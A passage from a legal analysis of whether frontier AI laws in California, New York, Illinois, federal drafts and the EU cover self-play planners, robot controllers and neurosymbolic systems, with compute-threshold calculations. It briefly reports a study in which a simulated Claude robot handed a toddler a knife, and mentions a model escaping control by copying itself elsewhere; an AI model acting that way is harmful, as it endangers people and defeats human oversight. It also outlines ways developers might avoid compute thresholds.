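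- *Agent-World* (2026) describes agents that learn by trial and error in many synthetic software environments. Their performance improved as the environments became more diverse.
- In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a language model plays the part of the environment. Practice in 4,000 simulated environments raised an agent's scores on two benchmarks by 4.3 and 7.1 points.

None of these systems is a pure self-play planner. NitroGen imitates human players, and the other three are built on language models, which makes them easier to classify. SIMA 2, for instance, starts from a Gemini model and outputs its keyboard and mouse commands as text, so it generates language and its training includes Gemini's broad data.

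The harder case is a planner that learns everything from its own experience. At least one company, Ineffable Intelligence, is working toward this. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company, whose cofounders include AlphaZero co-author David Silver, wants to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems.

### A planner for thousands of domains

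Suppose a developer trains one neural network, from random parameters, in 5,000 simulated domains. Some are games, and others simulate warehouses, power grids, chemical synthesis, financial markets and the defence of computer networks. The resulting planner receives a numerical description of a situation and picks from a list of possible actions. It can't read or write. The developer sells it as an all-purpose planner, and a customer with a new simulator can adapt it with a thousandth of the compute needed to train one from scratch.

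The planner is clearly an artificial intelligence model under California and New York law. Both states define a model as a kind of "system", so the model might include the search procedure as well as the network. The federal discussion draft limits a model to its parameter values, so under that draft the network alone would have to meet the tests.

The planner trained on a "broad data set" only if its experience counts as a data set. The phrase suggests a collection that exists before training begins, such as an archive of web pages. The planner creates its experience during training and may delete most of it before training ends. MuZero, for example, keeps only the most recent million board games in memory. But the training program samples from those stored games much as it would from any other collection of records, and the state definitions don't require the data to come from people. A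 court that excluded all machine-generated data would also have to exclude the synthetic text that developers use to train language models.

Breadth depends more on how different the domains are than on how many there are. A million random mazes are still one kind of task, and the 4,000 environments in *Qwen-AgentWorld* all belong to one framework for software agents. If the planner had practised only on 5,000 video games, a reader could call its data broad because the games differ so much, or narrow because they are all games. Adding warehouses, chemistry and computer networks makes "broad" the more natural description. The results in *Agent-World* also give a technical reason to treat varied environments like varied text, since the variety itself improved the agents.

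It is less clear whether the planner meets the "generality of output" criterion. It only chooses items from a list, but a language model does too, choosing each token from a fixed vocabulary. If this limit ruled out generality, language models would also fail, so generality has to depend on what the outputs can accomplish. On that reading the planner passes, because its choices can route trucks, balance a power grid or plan a chemical reaction.

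The best argument against treating the planner's output as general is that "action 17" has a meaning only inside one simulator, whereas sentences can express almost anything. A court might decide that the planner produces 5,000 kinds of specialised output and no general one. The Illinois General Assembly's bill can support either side. It requires a frontier developer to publish the languages its model supports, which suggests that the drafters expected every frontier model to use language. It also requires the developer to publish the model's "modalities of output", which suggests that the drafters expected output to take more than one form.

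The planner is "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks" because customers can reuse its trained parameters. If it had to be trained from random parameters for each new domain, as AlphaZero was for each new game, customers would be reusing only the algorithm, and the model would fail this test. The choice of domains also matters. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* finds that shared parameters seem to transfer skill with an interface, such as a keyboard and mouse, more widely than knowledge of a particular world. The planner might therefore adapt well to other video games but poorly to a hospital.

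The planner probably meets all four descriptive tests in the state laws. The test it is most likely to fail is "generality of output". If all its domains were games, "broad" and "distinctive" would also be in doubt.

### Is practice part of training?

In a hypothetical training run, updating the network takes 10^25 operations and generating the practice games takes 3 × 10^26. This 30-to-1 ratio is realistic. For each board game, MuZero used 1,000 chips for self-play and 16 for training, about 60 to 1. For each Atari game, it used 32 and 8, or 4 to 1, partly because it ran only 50 simulations per move instead of 800.

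| Operations counted | Total | American threshold (above 10^26) | European presumption (above 10^25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network updates only | 10^25 | Not met | Not met, because the total only equals the threshold |
| Updates and self-play | 3.1 × 10^26 | Met | Met, at 31 times the threshold |

The American result therefore depends on whether self-play is part of "computing for the original training run". A developer could argue that it isn't, because only the updates change the parameters. Playing a game produces data, and the state laws don't mention the computing used to produce data. Developers don't count the electricity that people used to write the web pages in a language model's training set, and a planner's games could likewise be treated as just training material.

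The argument for counting self-play is stronger. The planner generates its games during the run, using the network that learns from them, and the run could not continue without them. The statutes cover computing "for" the training run, which is broader than computing that directly adjusts parameters. They also list reinforcement learning among the later stages that count, and it requires a model to make attempts before anyone can score them. It would be odd to count those attempts when they follow an initial run on text but not when they make up the entire initial run.

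Leaving self-play out of the total would also make the threshold easy to avoid. A developer could hold the updates at 10^25 operations and use any amount of computing for deeper searches during self-play. This would improve the training examples without raising the official total.

A second question is whether to count the operations used to run the simulators. A physics simulation takes many operations, although the simulator isn't part of the planner. If updates and self-play together took 8 × 10^25 operations and the simulators took another 4 × 10^25, counting the simulators would put the model above the American threshold. The case for counting them is stronger when the simulator is part of the trained model. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), the Dreamer 4 agent first learns to predict video and then learns to act inside its own predictions, using one network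 for both. The simulator in *Qwen-AgentWorld* is a separate model, so the developer could more plausibly exclude its operations.

### The European classification

The European rules are clearer about how to count compute than about which kinds of model they cover. The first step is to decide whether the planner is a general-purpose AI model. For this step, the guidelines count only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. The planner's training used 10^25 operations of this kind, a hundred times the indicative threshold of 10^23. But the planner can't generate language, or images or video from text, so it doesn't meet the Commission's criterion.

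The guidelines emphasize language on the grounds that models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output gives such a wide range of abilities. That may be true of most current models, but Article 3(63) of the AI Act doesn't mention language, and the guidelines accept that, in exceptional cases, a model can be general-purpose without meeting the criterion.

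The Commission's chess example treats playing "chess or video games" as a narrow set of tasks, so the provider of a planner trained only on games, even 5,000 of them, could rely on it. The provider of the planner that also handles warehouses, chemistry and network defence could not, because the example covers only models limited to a narrow set of tasks. That planner probably meets the legal definition if it performs well across those fields. Until the Commission or a court confirms this, though, its provider can cite a published criterion that indicates the opposite.

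If the planner is a general-purpose model, the second step is simpler. The guidelines count compute used to generate private synthetic data towards the systemic-risk threshold. They don't mention self-play, but practice games are examples that a model generates for its own training. Counting them brings the total to 3.1 × 10^26, so the law would presume that the planner has high-impact capabilities.

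A provider need not count compute spent on training auxiliary models, such as "value functions", even if the auxiliary model is the same as the main one. A value function predicts how well things will turn out, and half of AlphaZero's output does this. A provider might therefore subtract the compute for some of the updates, but this would remove at most 10^25 operations and leave the self-play in the total.

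The other exception could be much larger. The guidelines also exclude the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be indistinguishable from other public data. A developer could publish all its practice games, subtract the 3 × 10^26 operations used to generate them, and be left with exactly 10^25, which doesn't exceed the threshold. The wording of the exception would support this calculation, but the Commission might well reject it, because the stated reason hardly applies to a developer that knows which games its own model played.

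### Would covering the planner serve the laws' purpose?

A planner that has practised attacking simulated computer networks could direct a real cyberattack. One that has practised chemical synthesis might find a way to make a nerve agent, although it could only give the steps as coded actions. Schrittwieser and colleagues mention that planning algorithms already have practical uses in chemical synthesis. The American definition of catastrophic risk describes both kinds of harm, so a law that left out such planners would be under-inclusive.

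A planner with the same architecture and the same compute, but trained only on games, poses neither danger. The two planners differ in the content of their simulators, which none of the five American tests refers to. The phrase "broad data set" is only a rough proxy for that content, because a planner that practised in many domains is more likely to have practised in a dangerous one. A developer could also use 3 × 10^26 operations to train a planner only to break into computer networks. Its data would be narrow and its output specialised, so the state laws would probably not cover it, even though it could be more dangerous than the all-purpose version.

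### Search at run time

AlphaZero keeps searching after its training ends. In the match against Stockfish, it had one minute per move and examined about 80,000 positions per second, or about 4.8 million in a full minute. That is 6,000 times the 800 simulations it used for each move in training. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero's strength rose faster with thinking time than Stockfish's did. Its parameters stayed the same, so this improvement added nothing to the training compute.

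The benefit of longer searches depends on how accurate the planner's model of the world is. In Go, MuZero continued to improve with searches up to 100 times longer than those in its training. In Atari games, it levelled off at about 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues think this is probably because its learned model was less accurate there. A planner for warehouses or computer networks could behave either way, and a developer would have to test it to find out.

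*Beyond Training* covers thresholds from the EU, the revoked American executive order and Britain's emerging code of practice. None of them takes account of this source of ability. The paper also cites research on four ways to build a highly capable model without crossing a training threshold. Three involve fine-tuning, reusing or expanding existing models. The fourth is to use more compute at run time, which requires no additional training.

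The state laws have the same gap. They count the compute used for "material modifications", and raising a planner's search limit from one second to one hour might be one, at least in California, where the law defines a model as a "system". But the developer makes that modification by changing one setting, which adds almost nothing to the total. Search during self-play counts as training on the broader reading, but the same search doesn't count when a customer runs it.

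The EU has more room to take search into account, because its systemic-risk category ultimately depends on capabilities. If the planner is a general-purpose model, the Commission could consider how it performs with an hour to search. But the result would depend on the test hardware, and a customer with a hundred times as many chips could get better plans from the model than its developer or the Commission had seen.

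## Would a general-purpose robot be covered?

A general-purpose robot is a machine that can do many different physical tasks on request, such as folding laundry, packing boxes or preparing a chemical sample. Most factory robots repeat movements that an engineer programmed. The newer, general-purpose kind runs on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs mainly motor commands. Developers usually build this model by further training an existing language model. Whether the laws cover the robot therefore depends mostly on how they treat motor commands as an output and how they treat the compute used to train the original language model.

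### How a vision-language-action model works

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a typical example from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. It has about 5 billion parameters in two main parts. The larger part started as Gemma 3, a 4-billion-parameter Google model that handles text and images. The smaller part, an "action expert" with 860 million parameters, generates movements. The robot repeats the same cycle as it works:

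1. The model receives images from up to four cameras, the positions of the robot's joints and a text prompt such as "peel vegetables".
2. The Gemma part converts these inputs into an internal description of the scene and the task.
3. The action expert starts from random numbers and refines them in five steps into 50 successive motor commands. Most of the company's robots follow 50 commands per second, so this is a plan for one second of movement.
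4. A simple control program drives the motors accordingly. After 15 or 25 commands, the robot switches to a new plan made from more recent images.

The model learns by imitation. Training adjusts the parameters to maximise the average of

log π(a | o, C)

where a is a recorded sequence of actions, o is what the robot's cameras and sensors had just registered, and C is the prompt. In other words, the model learns to give a high probability to the movements in the recordings. Many recordings come from people operating robots by remote control. Others show people doing chores or earlier models attempting tasks, sometimes badly. Labels for speed, quality and mistakes let the model learn from poor attempts without copying them, because the prompt can later ask for top quality.

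π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training, and 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. In one test it folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms for which the company had collected no laundry data. It succeeded in 80% of attempts, while ten expert human operators, who had never folded shirts with those arms either, managed 80.6%.

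*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a version of Google DeepMind's language model, Gemini, that was trained on thousands of tasks from three types of robot, along with public text, images and video. One set of parameters controls all three types of robot, and the model can write out its next steps in ordinary language before the robot moves.

The amount of training data is growing quickly. NVIDIA (2026) trained the April version of its GR00T model on just over 20,000 hours of first-person video. It trained GR00T 2, announced in November, on about 403,000 hours of such video plus 23,500 hours of remote-controlled robot work, according to the Chinese news report *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026). GR00T 2 succeeded in 40% of attempts at 50 unfamiliar tasks. Its success rate rose to 71% after one demonstration of each task and 95% after five.

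Robotics developers tend to report how many hours of data they used, not how many operations, but the rule of thumb gives a rough figure for the Gemma part of π0.7. Google trained Gemma on about 4 trillion tokens, so training took around 6 × (4 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^12), or 10^23, operations. This is a thousandth of the American threshold.

### A controller trained from scratch

Suppose a developer trains a 50-billion-parameter controller from scratch on 10 trillion tokens of robot recordings and first-person video from homes, warehouses and laboratories. If training takes about six operations per parameter per token, as it does for a typical language model, the total is 6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^24 operations. The controller understands instructions but outputs only motor commands, and the developer sells it for use in any two-armed robot.

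The robot's controller is clearly an "artificial intelligence model" under California law, which defines the term to cover systems whose outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments". Motor commands fit this definition even better than text, which affects the physical world only when a person or another machine acts on it.

Its data is also broad if the recordings show many kinds of work in many places. Ai and colleagues found that removing the most varied 20% of the robot data hurt π0.7's performance on new tasks much more than removing a random 20%.

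"Generality of output" is easier to establish for the controller than for the all-purpose planner. The planner's coded actions mean something different in each simulator, but a command to bend an elbow means the same thing in a kitchen and a warehouse, and a robot can combine such commands to peel a carrot or pack a suitcase. The statutes require generality of output, not several types of output, so the controller probably passes even if a developer objects that it produces only arm movements and can't answer a simple question.

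It is also adaptable. GR00T 2's five demonstrations per task amounted to less than three minutes of robot data. Parada (2026) reports in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that a small Google DeepMind model can learn to control a new two-armed robot, typically from fewer than 200 examples.

None of this changes the result in the three states, because 3 × 10^24 operations is 3% of the threshold. With a hundred times the compute, the same controller would probably be a frontier model.

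The controller used 30 times the EU's indicative threshold of 10^23 operations but, like the planner, it doesn't meet the Commission's criterion because of its type of output. The guidelines also list a model trained specifically for "modelling weather patterns or physical systems" as out of scope. A robotics company might cite this example because its controller has learned how objects move, but that exclusion applies only to models with a narrow set of tasks, and the controller can perform a wide range of them.

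The European Commission could still apply its exception for unusually general models. Recital 98 of the AI Act, an explanatory passage that the guidelines quote, supports this. It treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale, and it doesn't mention the type of output. The controller has 50 times that minimum. Predicting the next frame of a video is self-supervision, but copying a human operator's movements arguably isn't, because the operator provides the correct answer at each moment.

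Article 3(63) also requires the model to perform its tasks "competently". If the controller performed like GR00T 2, its provider could argue that a model that fails 60% of attempts at unfamiliar tasks isn't competent. The Commission could point to the 95% success rate after five demonstrations. The controller is probably a general-purpose model if it works well, but the provider could cite a published criterion to argue that it isn't.

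Even then, the law would not presume systemic risk, because training the controller took fewer than 10^25 operations. The provider would have only the ordinary duties, such as technical documentation and a summary of the training data, unless the Commission showed that the controller, which cannot write text, had capabilities equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

### A language model adapted for robots

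Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a language model, and someone then trains it on robot recordings with another 10^23. The total is 2.001 × 10^26 operations, and the robot training makes up 0.05% of it.

If the original developer does this work itself, all the compute counts in the three states. The result is a frontier model as long as it still meets the descriptive tests, which is easy to show if it can still write, as Gemini Robotics 1.5 can. But some developers limit the outputs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes a model derived from Gemma whose only outputs are "robot actions as numerical values". The same question about generality of output applies to such a model as to the controller trained from scratch.

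The result is clearer in the EU, where the Commission's guidelines treat anything a provider does to its model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, not as the creation of a new model. The robot version would therefore stay in the systemic-risk category with the language model, even if it could no longer generate text.

The American result is less clear if a different company does the robot training, as Physical Intelligence did with Google's Gemma. The second company's own 10^23 operations are far below the threshold, so the result depends on whether the earlier compute counts toward the model, the company or both.

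The earlier compute probably counts toward the model's total. California's definition covers the computing power used to train the model, regardless of whose it was. The total must include "the original training run" and any later modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The newcomer could argue that its own training on robot data was the original run. But the statute contrasts the original run with later changes to a "preceding" model, so the original run is most naturally read as the one that produced the language model.

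The newcomer probably doesn't inherit frontier developer status, because in California and New York that status depends on the computing power a company "has used, or intends to use", and the newcomer has used only a thousandth of the threshold amount. A regulator could respond that the definition of a frontier developer refers to the specifications for a frontier model, which include the original training run. But this reading would make the words about what the company "has used" almost meaningless.

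Illinois may be different, because the engrossed bill covers any developer that "initiates the training" of a frontier model, regardless of how much compute that developer uses itself. If fine-tuning counts as training, a small robotics company could become a frontier developer by starting to fine-tune a large enough language model. A court could avoid this result by deciding that only the original developer initiated the training. Either way, the heavier duties would apply only to a company with revenue above the limit.

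The original developer has duties even if the robotics company isn't a frontier developer. California defines "deploy" to include making a model available to others for modification, and its definition of "catastrophic risk" covers risks from a developer's deployment. The original developer should therefore consider what robotics companies might do with its model, but it can't test a robot that another company hasn't built yet.

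The European guidelines make a similar distinction more explicitly. The compute used to train any existing weights counts toward the new model's total, which here is 20 times the systemic-risk threshold. But a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original compute.

| | Controller trained from scratch | Adapted by the original developer | Adapted by another company |
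|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3 × 10^24 | 2.001 × 10^26 | 2.001 × 10^26 |
| Frontier model in the three states | No | Yes, if its output is still general | Probably, if its output is still general |
| Robot company is a frontier developer | No | Yes | No in California and New York, unclear in Illinois |
| General-purpose model in the EU | Unclear | Yes | Yes, if it still generates language |
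| Presumed systemic risk in the EU | No | Yes | Yes, if general-purpose, but the robot company isn't its provider |

The robots in all three columns could be equally good at cleaning a kitchen. The columns differ mainly in how much compute went into learning language and which company added the robot skills.

### Language models that control robots directly

Developers may not always need a separate robot model. Claude Fable 5.2, a general-purpose language model from Anthropic, scored 64.9% on a simulated test of 42 two-armed tasks, according to 易, while its predecessor scored 27.6%. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 did better than most models trained specifically to control robots. Some language models are still slow. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 74.8% of the tasks in another simulated test but took an average of 18.56 seconds to choose each action.

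Such a model is easy to classify, because connecting it to a robot doesn't change its training or its ability to write. Assessing its safety is harder. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) compared how five Claude models behaved in written scenarios and when controlling a simulated robot in the same situations. The models nearly always behaved well in writing, but when controlling the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings. One of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so the figures don't predict how often this would happen in a home. But they suggest that a developer who tested a model only with text could meet its legal duty to assess the model and still miss physical dangers.

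### Does simulated physics count as training?

Robot developers use simulators because real robots are slow and break. A simulator calculates how the robot's body, the floor and nearby objects would move, often for thousands of virtual robots at once. Whether these calculations count toward the legal thresholds depends on what the developer uses them for.

Some simulations are for practice. For example, NVIDIA used reinforcement learning in its Isaac Lab simulator to train the whole-body controller of an earlier GR00T system. Under the state laws, the arguments over whether the simulator's computation counts as training are much the same as for the planner's practice games. The argument for counting it is that the training program can't score a movement until the simulator has calculated its effects. The argument against is that the simulator would run the same way if nobody were training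 anything.

The EU's general rule is to count compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This favours counting the compute used for a robot's simulated practice, and Recital 111 of the AI Act includes "synthetic data generation" among the activities that count. However, the detailed guidance on synthetic data refers to "forward passes", which are calculations by a neural network. A conventional physics simulator doesn't perform any, so a provider could argue that this part of the guidance doesn't apply to it.

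Other simulations are tests. While developing Gemini Robotics 1.5, Google DeepMind ran more than 90% of its evaluation episodes in a simulator, mostly to compare designs quickly. The European guidelines exclude the computing used for such tests, and it is hard to count it as computing for a training run under the state laws.

For the controller trained from scratch, simulated practice would have to use more than 7 × 10^24 operations, a little over twice the training compute, to bring the total above the European threshold. Crossing the American threshold would take more than 9.7 × 10^25 operations, about 32 times the training compute. The adapted language model is already above both thresholds, so counting simulated practice would make no difference.

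### Could such a robot cause a catastrophe?

One robot in a kitchen is unlikely to cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but thousands of robots running the same model could if an attacker took control of them or a software update made them dangerous. Such harm would fit the American definition if, for example, the robots attacked people without meaningful human oversight. Robots could also do the laboratory work for someone making a weapon. Current models are still unreliable at such work. In one of NVIDIA's tests, a robot that had seen only human demonstrations placed and wetted filter paper in a laboratory funnel in 65% of attempts.

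Google DeepMind says its action-only model avoids many of the usual risks of generated content because it outputs movements and can't produce text. A robot version of a frontier language model may therefore be less able than the original to explain how to make a weapon, but more able to help someone carry out the steps, even though the total training compute is almost the same for both.

If the controller trained from scratch had physical skills good enough to cause this kind of harm, the state laws would be under-inclusive, because its low compute would keep it outside the definition no matter how many robots used it.

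### Is product safety law enough?

In the EU, there is a serious argument that frontier AI laws don't need to cover robots because product law already does. The Machinery Regulation of 2023, which replaces an older directive in January 2027, applies to robots regardless of their training compute. A manufacturer must assess the risks, design the machine to reduce them, document the design and provide emergency stops where needed. The control system must withstand foreseeable attempts by outsiders to cause a dangerous situation.

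The regulation also has rules for machines with "self-evolving" behaviour. These must not act beyond their "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct them at any time. If machine learning of this kind performs a safety function, such as detecting people and stopping the arm, an independent body has to assess it. It is uncertain whether a model counts as self-evolving if its parameters no longer change after release. A general-purpose robot's task is also hard to define, since people buy the robot to attempt almost any task.

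The AI Act's high-risk rules add requirements for risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Under the 2024 text, they apply to AI that is a product or a product's safety component, if product law requires an independent assessment. The Digital Omnibus moved the starting date for AI in products to August 2028 and made other changes, so a manufacturer should check the amended Act to see whether the rules apply to machinery directly or through the Machinery Regulation.

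A vision-language-action model may fall outside these high-risk rules if separate equipment keeps people safe. Google DeepMind recommends this design, with separate controllers to prevent collisions and safety mechanisms built into the hardware. This is sensible engineering, but it could mean that no one independently assesses the model that chooses the robot's actions.

Product law is best at preventing accidents, which the American definition of catastrophic risk mostly leaves out. A robot that hands a toddler a knife is a product safety problem, not a catastrophe in the statutory sense. Product law is weaker against each of the three forms of catastrophic risk:

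- **Weapons:** A manufacturer must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which usually means predictable mistakes and shortcuts by ordinary users. It doesn't have to assess whether someone could use the robot's skills to produce a chemical weapon.
- **Attacks without human oversight:** The rules on hacking and injury help, but each manufacturer assesses its own machine. Nobody has to assess what happens if robots from 20 manufacturers run the same model and fail together.
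- **Escape from control:** An emergency stop can halt one machine. It does nothing about a model that copies itself to another computer.

Product law also generally applies later, when a company sells a machine or puts it into use, whereas the state frontier laws can apply from the start of training. NVIDIA planned to release GR00T 2's parameters in December 2026 for anyone to download. Because a file of parameters isn't a machine, the Machinery Regulation would place the main responsibility on the companies that later put the model into robots. These European rules protect people in the United States only indirectly, if a manufacturer sells the same design in both markets.

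## Would a system that combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning be covered?

A neurosymbolic system joins a neural network to software that follows explicit rules, such as a program for logical deduction. Typically the network generates options to try, and the symbolic software works out the consequences or checks the result. The frontier laws regulate "models", so how they apply to such a system depends on whether that word covers the whole system or only the network. Legislators have defined the word in at least three ways, and one pending bill refers to a definition that doesn't exist yet.

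### How AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof work

AlphaGeometry, from Google DeepMind, solves geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for secondary-school students. A deduction engine and a language model take turns:

1. The engine starts from the facts in the problem and applies rules of geometry, which people wrote, until it finds nothing new.
2. If the engine hasn't reached the conclusion, the language model proposes an addition to the diagram, such as a new point.
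3. The engine runs again on the larger diagram, and the cycle repeats until it finds a proof or runs out of time.

Suppose a triangle ABC has equal sides AB and AC, and the system must prove that the angles at B and C are equal. If the language model suggests adding D, the midpoint of BC, the engine can find that triangles ABD and ACD have three matching sides, so they are congruent and the two angles are equal. The deduction is mechanical, but the system could add any number of points, so it needs a good guess about which one will help.

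*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Le and Luong, 2025) reports that AlphaGeometry2 solves 84% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, which is better than the average gold medallist. The first version solved 54%. Part of the gain came from extending the formal language for stating problems, which can now express 88% of them instead of 66%. The developers also improved the symbolic engine and adopted Gemini's architecture for the language model.

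The symbolic part can perform well without a network. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024) combined deduction like AlphaGeometry's with an older algebraic technique and tested this purely symbolic solver on 30 olympiad problems. The solver reached the level of a silver medallist and solved six more problems than any earlier traditional method. The algebraic technique needed very little computing.

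AlphaProof covers more of mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) illustrates this with a proof that if a = b then b = a. Lean displays a "proof state", which lists the known fact (a = b) and the goal (b = a). The prover chooses a tactic, an instruction that changes the state, and continues until no goals remain. Lean then assembles the complete proof, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks it.

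In AlphaProof, a neural network guides the search for tactics. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent modelled on AlphaZero that practised on millions of problems that software had translated into Lean. For the hardest problems, it generates millions of variants and learns from them before proving the original. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 IMO, enough for a silver medal. According to Nature Asia (2025), the developers acknowledged limitations on other kinds of difficult problem.

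Developers have since built many provers on stronger language models. Some have dropped the separate search and rely on the model's own reasoning, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026). A newer approach gives a general-purpose language model access to Lean without further training. Developers also still build dedicated provers, such as the open system for Lean 4 presented in *NanoProof* (2026). As of late 2026, a neurosymbolic system for mathematics is therefore often just a language model with a proof checker attached.

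AlphaGeometry does only geometry, so it isn't general under any of the laws. AlphaProof is a closer case because it writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that can express most of mathematics as well as statements about computer programs. But it produces only formal proofs, and a court would probably treat formal proof as a single field.

### Three definitions of "AI model"

A more general system makes the definitions easier to compare. Suppose a developer sells an all-purpose problem solver with three parts:

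- **Network:** A neural network proposes ways to approach a problem. Training it took 10^24 operations.
- **Engine:** A reasoning program, which engineers wrote by hand, works out what follows from each proposal.
- **Library:** A collection holds 100,000 small programs that the system wrote while solving earlier problems.

The library is like mathlib, the large collection of definitions and results that Lean users rely on, except that a machine wrote it. The system built it by attempting millions of problems in software, engineering and chemistry and saving the reusable parts of every program that worked. This took 3 × 10^26 operations and did not change the network's parameters. Without the library, the system can solve few difficult problems.

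California and New York define an AI model as a kind of "system", so the whole problem solver can qualify as a model. But California's statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, distinguishes a model from "other software" that a customer might combine it with, so the model can't include everything in the package.

The statute doesn't define where the model ends. A court could reasonably draw the line between parts that help generate the output and parts that only display, store or check it. AlphaGeometry's engine would then belong to the model, because it writes most of the proof. Lean's kernel would be separate software, because it only checks proofs and many people use it independently. In the problem solver, the engine and the library both help generate the answer, so the whole system is probably the model. If the developer sold only the network and customers attached their own engines and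 libraries, only the network would be the developer's model.

Even if the whole system is the model, the 3 × 10^26 operations count only if building the library was training. California's definition of a model weight suggests that training means adjusting numbers. But the statute doesn't define training, and the system did get better at its tasks by working through examples. The statute also counts operations used for "other material modifications" to an earlier foundation model. Adding a library that provides most of the system's ability is surely material, but this clause applies only if the system was already a foundation model without the library.

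The June 2026 draft from the U.S. House of Representatives gives a much clearer result, because it limits a model to parameter values calculated by machine learning. Engineers wrote the engine, and the library consists of programs, so only the network qualifies as a model. Its 10^24 operations are 1% of the threshold. The whole problem solver is still AI under the draft, which lists "cognitive architectures" as a form of artificial intelligence, but the frontier duties apply only to models.

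The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952) has a third definition of a model, as a "component of an artificial intelligence system" that produces outputs from inputs. Developers can derive it with "mathematical, computational, statistical, or machine-learning techniques". The network and the library both fit this definition, and the engine might too, since its rules come from mathematics. The developer could also describe all three together as one component of a larger product. The bill separately defines an "artificial intelligence system", in words close to California's definition of a model.

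S. 3952 has no compute threshold, and its title on standards and testing is voluntary. A law that added a threshold to its definition would have to specify how to divide a system into components. For example, if the developer split the library into four equal parts, each would account for only 7.5 × 10^25 operations.

### The missing definition in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, gives "artificial intelligence model" the meaning it has in 15 U.S.C. 9401, the definitions section of a 2020 law on AI research. But that section doesn't define the term. The version in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2022) defines eleven other terms, including "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, a more recent copy, lists no amendment since the original law.

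The drafters probably expected another bill to fill the gap. Representative Obernolte, who introduced the FRONTIER Act, also sponsored H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would add to section 9401 a definition of "artificial intelligence model" almost identical to the one in S. 3952. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the committee voted unanimously for the bill in June. According to Saxena, it had not reached the House floor by mid-September.

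The June draft wouldn't add the missing definition to section 9401 either. It defines the term only for its own purposes. Its amendments renumber the section to make room for five new entries but supply only two, "AI interpretability" and "adversarial robustness".

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act alone, a court would have to decide what "artificial intelligence model" means. It could borrow section 9401's definition of artificial intelligence, a "machine-based system" that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. That would cover the whole problem solver. But the same definition describes AI systems that turn what they perceive "into models" and then "use model inference", so a model there is part of a system. Engineers also usually use "model" for the trained function, and the FRONTIER Act has several provisions about model weights. The narrow reading, in which only the trained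 function is the model, therefore seems more likely. An ordinary language model is a model under either reading.

| Text | What the model is | Operations counted | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Probably the whole system | 3.01 × 10^26 if building the library was training, otherwise 10^24 | Unclear |
| June 2026 federal draft | The network | 10^24 | No |
| S. 3952 | Each component, or several together | No threshold | Not applicable |
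| FRONTIER Act alone | Undefined, but probably the network | Probably 10^24 | Probably not |
| FRONTIER Act with H.R. 9363 | Each component, or several together | Between 10^24 and 3.01 × 10^26 | Unclear |

Illinois doesn't define "artificial intelligence model" at all, so a court there would face much the same choice as under the FRONTIER Act alone.

The narrow definitions cover too little if the library contains dangerous programs, such as ones that break into computer networks. The neural network could be harmless by itself while the whole system is as capable of a cyberattack as a much larger language model. The broad definition would create more work for the developer, because every change to the engine or the library would also be a change to the model, and the developer would have to decide whether it was material.

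### The European line between models and systems

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between AI models and AI systems, which California combines. Article 3(1) defines an "AI system" in nearly the same words California uses to define a model. Under Recital 97, models are essential components of AI systems, but a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The Act's general-purpose and systemic-risk duties apply only to models.

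Under Recital 12, the definition of an AI system shouldn't cover systems that carry out operations automatically using only rules defined by people. A payroll program that applies tax rates is an example. This doesn't exclude all symbolic AI, because the same recital lists "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" among the techniques that allow a system to infer. The purely symbolic geometry solver is a borderline case because people wrote all its rules, but it uses them to derive results that nobody entered. AlphaGeometry is clearly an AI system because its language model learned from data. So is the problem solver, because it has a trained network and a machine-written library.

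The harder question is what counts as the problem solver's model, because the Act doesn't define "AI model" on its own. If the model is only the network, its 10^24 operations are ten times the indicative figure for a general-purpose model but a tenth of the level at which the law presumes systemic risk. To qualify as general-purpose, the network would also need to generate language, images or video, or show enough generality without the library. If the model also includes the engine and the library, and the computation used to build the library counts, the total is 30 times the systemic-risk level.

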